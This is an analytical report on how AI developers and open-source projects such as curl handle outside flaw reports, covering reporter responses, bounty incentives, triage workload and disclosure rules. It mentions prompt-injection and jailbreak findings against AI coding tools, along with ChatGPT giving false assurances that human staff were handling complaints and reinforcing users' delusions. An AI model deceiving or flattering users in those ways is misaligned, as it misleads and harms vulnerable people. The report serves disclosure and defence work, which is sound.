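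Group notices suit people who saw a bad answer and moved on. Someone like Allan Brooks, who wrote to OpenAI about serious psychological harm, needs a reply from a person who has read his case. He might reasonably find a mass email about a model's improved score insulting.

Public summaries reach people who left no contact details and users who have never reported anything. An anonymous reporter could look up a reference number on a public page to see whether the company had acted. Sjoberg and colleagues suggest that seeing other people's problems fixed may encourage people to send a first report, though they did not test this.

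A summary is less useful to a reporter who cannot tell whether it covers their case. It can also mislead if the developer lists only its successes, so the developer should also list how many reports are still open and how many led to no change. For most accepted reports, the developer could send a short group notice with a link to the public entry. If a flaw is dangerous, it may have to send the notice privately and publish the entry later.

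### Public credit

The evidence that public recognition brings people back is mixed. Buntaine and colleagues told some of their Kampala reporters that a local leader would announce their names at a community meeting, and this did not increase reporting. The test was weak because only 38% of the leaders the researchers could reach afterwards had made the announcement. They also cite an experiment on Wikipedia in which a symbolic award increased the share of editors who stayed active by 20% over a year. Bug hunters ranked reputation well below money and learning, though it may matter more to a student looking for a first job than to someone who already has many findings.

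Crediting reporters takes a developer little effort, so it is worth offering even on this evidence. But the developer should ask before naming anyone. A person who reported sexualised images of herself may want no public connection with the case, and an employee who reported a failure at work may fear trouble with their employer.

A public thank-you can also reveal too much. If a company thanks someone for finding a gap in its biological weapons safeguards and hasn't yet closed it, attackers learn that there is something to look for. Publishing the remaining success rate could be worse, because attackers who knew that a method still worked in 3% of attempts would keep trying it. The company could tell the reporter privately that it had reduced the problem but not removed it, and leave out the rate if the message might spread.

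The company could still give credit immediately by adding the person's name to a general list of contributors, without a date or description of the finding. It could also send researchers who need evidence of their work a private letter confirming that they reported a serious flaw, then credit them more fully in public once the details are safe to publish. If the flaw might never be fully repaired, the company should agree with the researcher on a description that leaves out the method, so the credit doesn't have to wait for a complete repair.

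## What reporters do when nobody answers

When a company ignores a report, the reporter may give up, try again, publish the finding, complain to a regulator or journalist, or sell what they know. Nobody has counted how many give up, and a company can easily overlook them because it sees only fewer reports. Publication is easier to document. In a 2016 survey of security researchers, more than a quarter had published a vulnerability because a deadline for responding had passed.

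### Giving up

*Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports the results of that survey, which a working group of companies, researchers and civil liberties organisations ran through NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. Only 4% of the 414 respondents typically told nobody about the vulnerabilities they found. The group recruited people through the press, social media and its own contacts, so it mainly reached people who already cared about disclosure. Someone who had given up on reporting would have had little reason to reply. The 4% may also have kept quiet for reasons other than unanswered reports, since 60% of respondents cited the threat of legal action as a reason to hesitate.

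When a company loses reporters, it can mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in its product. Suppose it gets 100 reports a month, 60 from regular reporters and 40 from people writing for the first time, and then stops replying. Each month a quarter of the remaining regulars give up, and no newcomer becomes a regular. About 80% of regulars' reports are valid, compared with 40% of newcomers'. With these invented figures, the reports would change as follows, even though the product fails as often as before.

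| | Before | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from regulars | 60 | 11 |
| Reports from newcomers | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 51 |
| Valid reports | 64 | 25 |
| Valid share | 64% | 48% |

A manager who looked only at the total might announce that complaints had halved. The lower valid share is a warning, but the manager could also take it as proof that outside reports aren't worth much and cut the team that reads them. The company could avoid this mistake by asking some of the regular reporters who stopped why they did. It could also count the serious flaws it first learned about from a blog post or a journalist. If that number rises while private reports fall, people have probably stopped using the private channel.

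### Trying again

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, spent months trying to get an answer from the makers of Cursor, an AI coding tool. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the company emailed Cursor's published address for security reports on 15 December 2025 and asked three days later whether the email had arrived. In January it posted on LinkedIn asking for a contact. Cursor's head of security replied two days later, explaining that an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's private bug bounty.

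Mindgard resubmitted the report through HackerOne. Reviewers closed it the next day as out of scope, then reopened it after Mindgard objected and HackerOne reproduced the problem. HackerOne confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the report. Mindgard asked for updates three times between February and April and wrote directly to the head of security, but Cursor did not answer. Mindgard published the details on 14 July, seven months after its first email.

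Persistence sometimes works, as when the LinkedIn post brought a lost report back to Cursor's attention. But a company notices persistence only if somebody recognizes that the messages concern the same flaw. A reminder sent to a mailbox nobody reads will also go unread, and a company that counts messages may record five attempts to report one flaw as five reports.

Some reporters go through an intermediary instead. About a quarter of the researchers in NTIA's survey typically worked with a third party, such as a bounty platform or the CERT Coordination Center. An intermediary may have better contacts than the reporter, but HackerOne could not get an update from Cursor either.

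### Publishing

Most researchers in the survey wanted information more than money. Ninety-five per cent expected a company to tell them when it had resolved the problem, but only 58% had received such a notice. Two-thirds expected regular updates, while 15% expected payment. Some had published after a missed deadline, and another 20% had seriously considered doing so.

These figures count people who had published at least once, perhaps out of dozens of reports, so they do not show what share of ignored reports end in publication. Some of the missed deadlines may also have followed a long conversation. Respondents could tick contradictory answers, too. About 61% described their communication with companies as mostly productive, and 55% as mostly frustrating.

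Many of these researchers would probably have waited longer if the company had explained the delay. Of those who expected a timetable for repairs, only 18% thought a company should keep to it whatever the circumstances. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy is similarly flexible about vulnerabilities its own staff find in other organisations' software. Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days for the more serious vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch comes out, but it may allow more time if the software's maker is "engaged and making progress".

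In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series on his blog, Embrace the Red, about weaknesses in AI products, mostly coding tools. The series's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Companies had fixed many of the flaws, but Rehberger explained in the introduction, *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), that he also wanted to draw attention to companies that did not respond. Halfway through the month, Willison reported in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) that "an alarming number" of the flaws remained unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Willison gives no count, and some of those companies may have replied to Rehberger but declined to make a change.

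Four of the 29 posts concerned the coding tool Windsurf. The security firm HiddenLayer reported a separate finding to Windsurf on 1 August 2025 and sent a reminder two weeks later. According to the timeline in HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), the firm received no response and published after 77 days.

Waiting for a reply can also be dangerous. On 1 January 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan reported a weakness in the automated system that sorted incoming bug reports for Cline, another coding tool. Cline did nothing until he published on 9 February, then removed the vulnerable parts within 30 minutes, according to its own account, quoted in skybrian-links. An attacker had been targeting the weakness since 28 January, before Khan published, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. On 17 February somebody released an unauthorised version of Cline.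 Snyk, a security company, traces this to a stolen credential that Cline had not properly revoked.

These cases are easy to find because the researchers published them. We would not see similar reports whose authors gave up. Publishing is also a poor option for the most dangerous AI flaws. Rich Barton-Cooper, who got only an automated reply from SpaceXAI about a possible chemical weapons risk, could not safely post his method online. Because responsible reporters will keep such details secret, a company risks the least embarrassment by ignoring the most important reports.

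### The six Microsoft vulnerabilities

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher known as Chaotic Eclipse began publishing unpatched Windows vulnerabilities, with code that exploited them. By late May the researcher had published six, and attackers had used three, according to Paganini (2026), in *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible*.

The researcher blames Microsoft for the breakdown. According to CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Doubles Down on Opposition to Public Disclosure*, the researcher says they first contacted the company privately, but it ignored their tickets and emails. In a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026), they also accused Microsoft of humiliating them and deleting the account they had used to report bugs.

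Microsoft's security team gives a different version of events in *A shared responsibility* (2026). It wrote that the company had not received the details of the six vulnerabilities before publication, and that releasing such code for unpatched flaws is "never justifiable". A spokesperson added that Microsoft does not remove accounts from its reporting portal and could not tell which account the researcher meant.

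Both sides could be partly right. The researcher may have asked Microsoft to talk, perhaps about earlier reports, without handing over these six. Their correspondence is not public, so outsiders cannot check, and the case is weak evidence that silence leads to publication. It does show that users bear the risk when relations break down. Attackers could use the published code against Windows users, who had no part in the quarrel, until Microsoft released its patches.

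Microsoft's response may also have worried other researchers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the researcher's account. Microsoft warned in its post that its Digital Crimes Unit would pursue attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". CPO Magazine reports that this angered security professionals, who took it as a hint of lawsuits. Microsoft later promised "a respectful and professional experience for all researchers", in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek.

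A company that retaliates against one reporter may lose early warnings from others. Transluce, for example, reserves the right to give no advance notice to AI developers that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers or offer no safe harbour.

### Regulators, journalists and buyers

Ordinary users are less likely to publish a technical report, but they can complain to a regulator. For Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, journalists used a public records request to obtain complaints about ChatGPT from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection in the US. The FTC had received 93 such complaints in about a year.

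In a March 2025 complaint, a mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his medication during a delusional breakdown. She had not complained to OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. A user in Virginia, who had stayed awake for more than 24 hours in fear of being murdered, asked for immediate contact with a human at the company. A user in Pennsylvania complained that ChatGPT had repeatedly given false assurances that human support staff were handling the problem. Allan Brooks received similar assurances.

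Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed personal details. Some of the 93 were about cancelling subscriptions or fake ChatGPT websites. The total is tiny compared with ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users at the time, but it depends on how many people thought of writing to the FTC, so it is a poor measure of how many came to harm. A company may not learn of such complaints until the regulator acts or a journalist contacts it.

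Selling a finding is the least visible outcome, because the company may learn of the sale only when somebody uses the flaw. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate, well-paid channel exists, but gives no example of a sale. Even if sales are common, poor replies may have little to do with them, since someone willing to sell to criminals might do so whenever the criminals offered more than the company.

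### Why companies stay silent

Some reports go unanswered by accident or because the company has too few staff. Cursor's first failure came from a broken automated system, and Cline's quick repair suggests it could have fixed the problem weeks earlier if someone had dealt with the report. Publication works well in such cases because it gets the company's attention.

It works less well when the company does not consider the finding a flaw. After Mindgard published, Cursor told the news site Dark Reading that the problem fell outside its definition of a security issue, because customers are responsible for checking the material they open with its tool. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* disputes this, noting that makers of similar software have treated the same kind of problem as a vulnerability and fixed it. But Cursor conceded that it should have told Mindgard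 its decision. If it had done so in January, they could have argued about it then, and Mindgard could have warned users months sooner.

Willison suspects that many of the flaws Rehberger reported stayed unfixed because the fixes would have made the tools much less useful. Staff may find it awkward to tell a researcher that the company has decided not to fix a real flaw. They may not reply at all, which leaves the researcher waiting for a fix that isn't planned.

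Other reports are no particular team's responsibility. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods, compares the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic articles. Another version of the study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), concludes that companies and researchers concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents involved harmful content. A report of harmful content may therefore reach a security team that considers it someone else's job and doesn't pass it on.

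### Would a reply be used in court?

Companies may also fear that a reply will help somebody sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason not to acknowledge jailbreak reports. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated. Its support for the bill shows that OpenAI was concerned about lawsuits, but not that it or any other company ignored a report for that reason.

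A lawsuit filed the same month shows how lawyers can use a company's reply. The plaintiff, who uses the name Jane Doe, alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and business contacts. According to the *Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Edelson PC, she reported him to OpenAI by name on 13 November 2025 and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI's support staff replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that they were reviewing it, but she heard nothing more. The man's messages turned into death threats, and police arrested him in January. These are allegations, and OpenAI had not publicly responded when news of the lawsuit broke, according to eWEEK.

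The reply clearly helps her case, because her lawyers quote one phrase from it to argue that OpenAI understood the danger. But her own email was dated, identified the man and described what he was doing. If OpenAI had never answered, her lawyers could still have used that email as evidence that the company knew, and could have added that it ignored a stalking victim.

The complaint also relies on decisions that OpenAI put in writing. In August 2025 an automated system flagged the man's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI closed the account and rejected his appeal, then restored it the next day and apologised for the mistake. Written decisions can hurt a company if they later look careless, but they can also help a company that investigated properly and had good reasons for its decision. A company that ignores a report has no such evidence, while the reporter can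 still prove that they sent it.

NTIA's working group recognised that liability could also be a reason to handle reports properly. Its questionnaire for companies listed concern about liability among the possible reasons for having a disclosure process, but its report does not include the number of companies that chose it.

Jane Doe's case suggests that replying sympathetically and then doing nothing is a bad idea, though it does not settle whether a court would hold a company liable for failing to follow up. Before investigating, staff can confirm the date and say who will look at the report, without commenting on how serious it is.

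### When silence is reasonable

Staff should not have to keep talking to someone who insults or threatens them. Chaotic Eclipse, for instance, threatened to release more vulnerabilities that would "shatter the company's bones". An abusive person can still find a real flaw, so the company should keep reading their reports even if it stops replying. Microsoft's stated policy is to accept submissions from anyone, "regardless of past interactions or reputation".

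AI developers need to be more careful than most companies with messages that seem merely strange. Most companies could ignore such a message without missing a fault in their product, but it may be a sign that a chatbot is reinforcing a user's delusions. Jane Doe's former boyfriend wrote to OpenAI that he needed help in a matter of life or death, and that he was writing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them. According to her lawyers, OpenAI had already answered his complaint about his subscription by telling him to check that he was using the right account. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe. These emails were among the first signs of the problem, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

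A company may also need to withhold information during an investigation. If it is watching an attacker use a flaw, a detailed reply could reach the attacker and prompt them to change tactics. When the report is about another user, privacy rules may prevent the company from revealing what it did to that person's account. It can usually still confirm receipt and say that it cannot discuss the outcome. In a case like Jane Doe's, it could also tell her how the police can request the records.

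A company doesn't need to reply each time someone resends a report it has already rejected with reasons, as long as staff check for new evidence. If an investigation delays a reply, the company should assign a named employee to review the delay on a set date. Otherwise the investigation may end without anyone remembering to write back.

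## Answering when reports arrive faster than people can read them

Prompt replies do not guarantee good reports. In September 2025 the maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, answered new security reports within an hour on average, yet fewer than one in twenty of that year's reports described a real vulnerability. The reports improved in 2026, after curl stopped paying for them, but so many arrived that the maintainers could barely keep up. GitHub and Apple, which have far more staff, also began limiting what people could send. Such limits save time but keep out some good reports.

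### What happened at curl

Phones, cars and games consoles use curl. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. From April 2019, outsiders could earn money through HackerOne for finding vulnerabilities in curl, and over almost seven years they received more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones.

At first the maintainers could reject bad reports quickly, but AI made them look better. On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user with a decent reputation sent a neat description of a memory error and a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error. He had to question the sender repeatedly before concluding that afternoon that the error did not exist.

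In May 2025 curl began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent what the maintainers considered AI junk (announcement quoted in Willison, 2025). According to the open-source news site LWN, the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to using AI, and a banned user could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming the senders helped somewhat, but not enough.

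According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), only about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were obvious AI junk, and about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. The maintainers often suspected that AI had contributed to the rest but could not be sure.

The seven people on curl's security team kept replying quickly, as Stenberg described in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). He gave a figure of one hour for the first response, but judging a report could take several people hours to days.

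On 31 January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports dropped substantially, but GitHub's system lacked features the maintainers needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports. They returned to HackerOne on 1 March but did not resume payments, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

By April 2026, curl was again confirming about 15% of reports as vulnerabilities, but reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*). By May there was more than one a day. Good reports also took more work than bad ones, because for each confirmed vulnerability Stenberg had to write a patch, find out when the fault entered the code and write a public advisory.

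In 2025, curl received two to four reports a week and confirmed fewer than 5% of them, or at most about one vulnerability every five weeks. In May 2026, it had already confirmed twelve about halfway through an eight-week release cycle. A manager who looked only at the share of valid reports would have thought the situation had improved, even though Stenberg's wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

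In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg ignored one that arrived by email. Rules for organisations that issue CVE numbers require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, but no such case arose. The team came back rested, but Stenberg admitted in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that he did not yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage. He had expected a backlog of reports to arrive in August, but two weeks after reopening, the number of reports was still "rather low", according to his weekly email of 14 August 2026.

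By mid-October about ten reports a day were arriving, according to Stenberg's email of 24 October. Some people advised him to ignore anything that involved AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* that every recent report had involved AI to some extent and that many identified real faults, so ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

The curl team instead decided to handle vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public on GitHub from 26 October. Over the previous few years, it had quickly judged more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity. Stenberg, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), expected each report to take as much effort as before but hoped more people would share the work. But attackers also see the flaw before a fixed version is released.

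| Period | Paid? | Main channel | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 2 to 4 a week | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub, private | Far fewer | No figure |
| March to May 2026 | No | HackerOne | More than 1 a day by May | 15–16% in April |
| July 2026 | No | Closed | 1, by email | Not assessed |
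| Mid-October 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 10 a day | No figure |
| From 26 October 2026 | No | GitHub, public, for minor flaws | Harder to count | 11% in one batch |

The 11% comes from 45 alleged vulnerabilities that an Anthropic scanning service sent in November, at curl's request. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). About 91% of the findings therefore identified a real problem. The 11% is not comparable with April's figure because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counted as a low-severity vulnerability.

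Handling reports in public had not ended the strain by 5 December. Stenberg wrote in an email that day that curl had 19 vulnerabilities to publish with its next release, and that the team had postponed another batch of 25 findings until after it.

### Money, platform or better AI?

Payments and the platform changed at the same time, so it is unclear which change led to February's drop. Stenberg suggested that people sending junk reports might not yet have worked out where to send them.

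When curl returned to HackerOne, reports rose well above their 2025 level even though curl no longer paid for them. Ending payments may have discouraged people hoping for easy money, but it did not keep the total down for long.

Better AI tools are the most likely reason for the improvement in quality. When Stenberg asked other open-source developers on the social network Mastodon, people from more than two dozen projects said they had seen the same trend. Those projects probably hadn't all just ended a bounty. The poll was informal, though, and people who had seen no change had less reason to answer.

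Payment alone does not explain the earlier junk reports either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of curl's problem but does not know why curl suffered more than the others. By April 2026, Ruby was among the projects that said they were receiving the newer flood of good reports.

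Some of the variation may have been unrelated to curl's decisions. The project received seven reports in one April week and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's email of 11 April 2026. Two weeks later it went several days without a report, and in his email of 24 April Stenberg mentioned a joke that higher prices for using AI models might be responsible.

The curl case shows that a fast first reply is not enough to keep report quality high. Speed may still have made a difference, but curl did not answer some people slowly for comparison. Explanations may also teach people less when AI produces most of the report. The students in the BeeWatch experiments had to identify the next bumblebee themselves, but someone who pastes an AI's output into a form may not read the advice.

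### What happened when Google paid more

Higher rewards can improve reports if a company offers them for the findings it most wants. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for vulnerabilities in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, but did not increase rewards for the least sensitive ones.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before this change with the six months after it. The study counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities reported by 487 people, excluding those from special events or grants. It also examined two Google programmes whose published rewards had stayed much the same.

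The average number of vulnerabilities rose from about 37 to 50 a month, an increase of 13 (95% interval 4 to 22). The two comparison programmes showed no clear change. People found six vulnerabilities in the most sensitive systems in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. Findings that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month. The number of high or critical severity findings also rose, but their share of the total did not clearly rise.

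The total responded only weakly to money. By the researchers' estimate, doubling the average payment would bring about 20% more vulnerabilities.

Experienced participants found more of the valuable vulnerabilities after the change, which suggests they had shifted their attention to these bugs. The number of newcomers hardly rose, and most never found a valid bug. However, a small group who arrived after rewards rose were unusually productive. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder for the higher rewards, or moved from other companies' bounty programs.

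Google launched a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, which could have attracted reports on its own. When Wang and colleagues excluded all Cloud vulnerabilities, the rise in the total disappeared, but the increases in the most sensitive systems and in exceptional findings remained. The study therefore supports the claim that rewards redirect effort more strongly than the claim that they increase the total.

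It also counts only vulnerabilities that Google's staff had already confirmed. Junk reports could have doubled without affecting the results, and junk was the problem at curl. The data end in 2024, before AI bug-hunting tools became common.

### The changes at GitHub and Apple

GitHub is trying to reward quality by splitting its bounty in two. It announced in *Next chapter* (2026) that from 27 July it would pay $250 to $10,000 for findings in its public programme, and $1,000 to $30,000 or more in an invitation-only one. Researchers can qualify for the invitation-only programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Those who qualify also get faster replies, so reviewers' time is part of the reward.

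The public programme now requires reporters to have a minimum score on HackerOne, which reflects how companies judged their earlier reports. People below the threshold can make up to four initial submissions to prove themselves.

Earlier in 2026, GitHub's *Raising the bar* set out what a report must contain. Researchers may use AI, but they must check its output and include a working demonstration. GitHub also listed problems it does not accept, such as harm caused by a user asking an AI tool to read hostile material. Publishing the list in advance can spare researchers a wait like the one Mindgard had with Cursor.

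Apple automatically confirms each report and gives the reporter a page where they can follow its status. Staff update the page when they review the report, when they decide on its impact and, for accepted reports, when they have dealt with the problem. This keeps reporters informed without staff having to write to each one.

Apple may stop processing someone's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly send invalid ones, including unchecked AI findings. More than two pauses can lead to permanent removal. But Apple will still look at a paused researcher's report if it contains proof that staff can verify quickly. One form of proof is a Target Flag, a marker in a protected part of Apple's software that an attacker should not be able to obtain.

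In June 2026 Apple also limited how many new reports a researcher could have open at once and introduced a 30-day cooling-off period. It told the *Financial Times* that researchers "can easily request an increase", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*.

The limit blocked at least one good source. Bynario, a seven-person security company, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in Apple's Mac software in three weeks. It reached the limit after sending Apple five reports in 2026, so it could not report a bug that would give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario after the newspaper took up the story, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). It is unclear whether Bynario had asked for a higher limit. A message telling people they have reached the limit should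 at least explain how to request an exception.

### Ways to keep replies affordable

An AI developer could start by requiring each report to include the exact prompt, the date, the product and a short summary in the reporter's own words. Stenberg complains that AI-assisted reports now run to hundreds of lines, and he prefers those that open with a paragraph written by a person. Required fields can turn away users who no longer have the conversation or are too upset to fill in a form. The developer could let these users leave fields blank and ask them for the details later.

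Developers save even more time when software can check the proof in a report. A developer could put an invented secret in a test account and ask researchers to make an AI agent reveal it. Anyone who sends in the secret has shown that the agent leaked it. This works for leaks of private data but not for flattery or bad medical advice, so the developer should not require such proof for every report.

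Grouping duplicate reports becomes more useful as more people use similar AI tools to test the same product. Stenberg already receives duplicates so detailed that he doubts people wrote them. But staff may group reports of two different flaws that look alike, fix only one flaw, and close the valid report about the other.

Sender reputation is a poor way to judge reports from ordinary users. Allan Brooks and Ashley St. Clair had no record of good reports when they asked for help, and most people in their position never will. A good record doesn't guarantee a good report either, as Stenberg found with the imaginary memory error. A developer can use reputation to decide which technical reports to read first, but a low score should not stop anyone from sending one.

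Limits on open reports mostly affect people who send a lot, whether their reports are good or bad. Someone determined to send junk can open another account, while an honest company like Bynario may stop reporting. The developer could let reporters keep extra findings in a private queue and choose which one staff see next, so the most serious finding doesn't wait behind five minor ones.

AI can help with triage by repeating the reported prompt, looking for similar reports and listing missing details. MacRumors reports that Apple already uses AI to parse submissions, although people do most of the checking. Software that tests each prompt only a few times will miss rare failures. AI also should not make the final decision. Anthropic's scanner labelled all 45 of its findings at curl as vulnerabilities, and one of its proposed changes would have introduced the flaw it warned about. AI developers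 have a further reason for caution, because a model that does not recognise its own flattery might reject complaints about it.

Handling reports in public lets outsiders help with the work and check the decisions. Under the system described in Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), anyone can comment on a report or argue that the maintainers have rated it wrongly, and the maintainers may reconsider. An AI developer could handle reports of invented facts or faulty arithmetic this way. It would also need a private channel, because it could not safely publish working jailbreaks and would otherwise lose reports from people who do not want to expose a private conversation.

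People have also suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected this because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people with genuine findings. A fee would be even worse at an AI company, because users who had been harmed would have to pay to complain.

Reports that someone is in danger should bypass all these limits. Some people will exaggerate to get through, so staff should skim each of these reports before deciding whether it is urgent. A company that receives such reports would find it hard to justify a month-long closure like curl's.

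### An example in reviewer hours

Suppose an AI developer receives 600 reports a week, not counting urgent ones, which a separate team handles. All the figures here are invented. The reviewers have 100 hours a week in total and need 30 minutes to test and answer each report. Sixty-four of the reports describe a real flaw that the developer does not yet know about.

Reading every report would take 300 hours. If staff read reports in the order they arrive, they get through 200 and find about 21 of the 64 new flaws. The other 400 go into a backlog that grows every week.

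The company therefore adds three measures. First, it makes a few fields on the report form mandatory, and 120 people give up. Software then picks out 200 likely duplicates, and staff spend three minutes checking each. Finally, software tries to reproduce the failures in the remaining 280 reports. Staff fully review the 100 it can reproduce, and spend five minutes on each of the other 180 before closing it.

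| Measures in place | Staff hours a week | New flaws lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 needed, 100 available | About 43, unread |
| Required fields | 240 needed, 100 available | 12, because people give up |
| Required fields and grouping | 150 needed, 100 available | 4, merged by mistake |
| Required fields, grouping and software tests | 75 | 6, not reproduced |

With all three measures, the reviewers find 42 new flaws, twice as many as before, and every report gets an answer. They still miss 22, including 12 from people who never finished the form. Those 12 won't appear in any count of rejected reports, so to find them the company would have to contact some of the people who abandoned the form and ask what they had wanted to say.

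The reviewers also have 25 hours left, which they could spend fully reviewing 50 reports chosen at random from the 180 that the software could not reproduce. On average, this would find one or two of the six flaws missed among those 180. Over several weeks, it would also show whether the software was rejecting too many good reports.

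## What to promise, and in what words

The most relevant laws and standards do not clearly require an AI developer to reply to someone who reports an ordinary bad answer. They deal mainly with security weaknesses, illegal content and serious incidents, so developers have to decide for themselves most of what to promise. A developer can set firm deadlines for replies and decisions, because those depend largely on staffing, but it cannot honestly set one for every repair.

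### What existing rules require

The international standard on outside security reports, ISO/IEC 29147, is voluntary (ISO, 2020). It allows anyone to be a reporter, including an ordinary user. A company that adopts it must give its preferred contact method in its published vulnerability disclosure policy. ISO recommends that the policy also tell reporters what communication to expect, but leaves legal terms and a publication timetable optional. A policy could therefore meet every requirement and still offer no safe harbour. The standard defines a vulnerability as behaviour that breaks a security policy, which might include a jailbreak but not normally flattery or an invented fact.

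US federal agencies have firmer duties. In Binding Operational Directive 20-01, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) ordered civilian agencies to publish a policy for reports about their internet-accessible systems. According to HackerOne's summary, *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, agencies must set target times for confirming receipt, judging a report and resolving the problem, including telling the reporter the outcome. They may not limit testing to vetted people or try to stop reporters from telling others what they found. OpenAI's and Anthropic's private jailbreak bounties impose both restrictions, but the directive does not apply to companies.

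Agencies that follow CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* promise to confirm receipt within three business days, the same period that Anthropic and OpenAI use for security reports. They also promise to explain anything that might delay a repair. The template has no deadline for a decision, and it asks researchers to allow a reasonable time for repairs before publishing.

The EU's Digital Services Act does bind companies. Article 16 covers reports to hosting services, which store material for their users, about content the reporter considers illegal. The company must confirm receipt if the reporter left an electronic address, then tell them its decision and how to challenge it. Both replies must come "without undue delay", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, tells users they can complain to it if a company's reporting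 system is inadequate.

These duties could help someone in the EU who reports an illegal deepfake on a social network, but probably not someone who got bad medical advice in a private chat, because that advice is usually neither illegal nor posted by another user.

Article 12 of the same law also requires services to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools, according to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2024). But access to a person is not enough. OpenAI's support staff replied to Allan Brooks but did not deal with his complaint.

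The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers AI failures more directly. It is one voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, and the Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

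Companies that sign this chapter agree to tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. If a company learns that its model led to a death, it must normally tell the EU's AI Office within 10 days. It has 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Brooks's case might qualify as serious harm, but a dangerous answer that hurt nobody would not. These deadlines apply to the company's report to the regulator, and the person who reported the incident has no matching right to an answer.

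California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, lets members of the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and requires developers of the most powerful models to do so. The term covers catastrophic harm and a few other dangerous events, such as certain losses of control over a model, so it excludes nearly all the failures that users encounter. As enacted, the law gives members of the public no right to a reply from the developer.

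### Protecting people who test and publish

A developer's terms of use may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel warn that broad readings of these terms can deter people from looking for flaws. They want developers to promise not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher broke the company's published testing rules. They also want flaw-reporting programmes to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and to let anonymous reporters stay in contact with staff while the company reproduces and repairs a flaw.

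The same group of researchers wants protection from punitive account bans as well as lawsuits, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). A ban can do harm even without a lawsuit, because a researcher who loses their account cannot check whether a repair worked.

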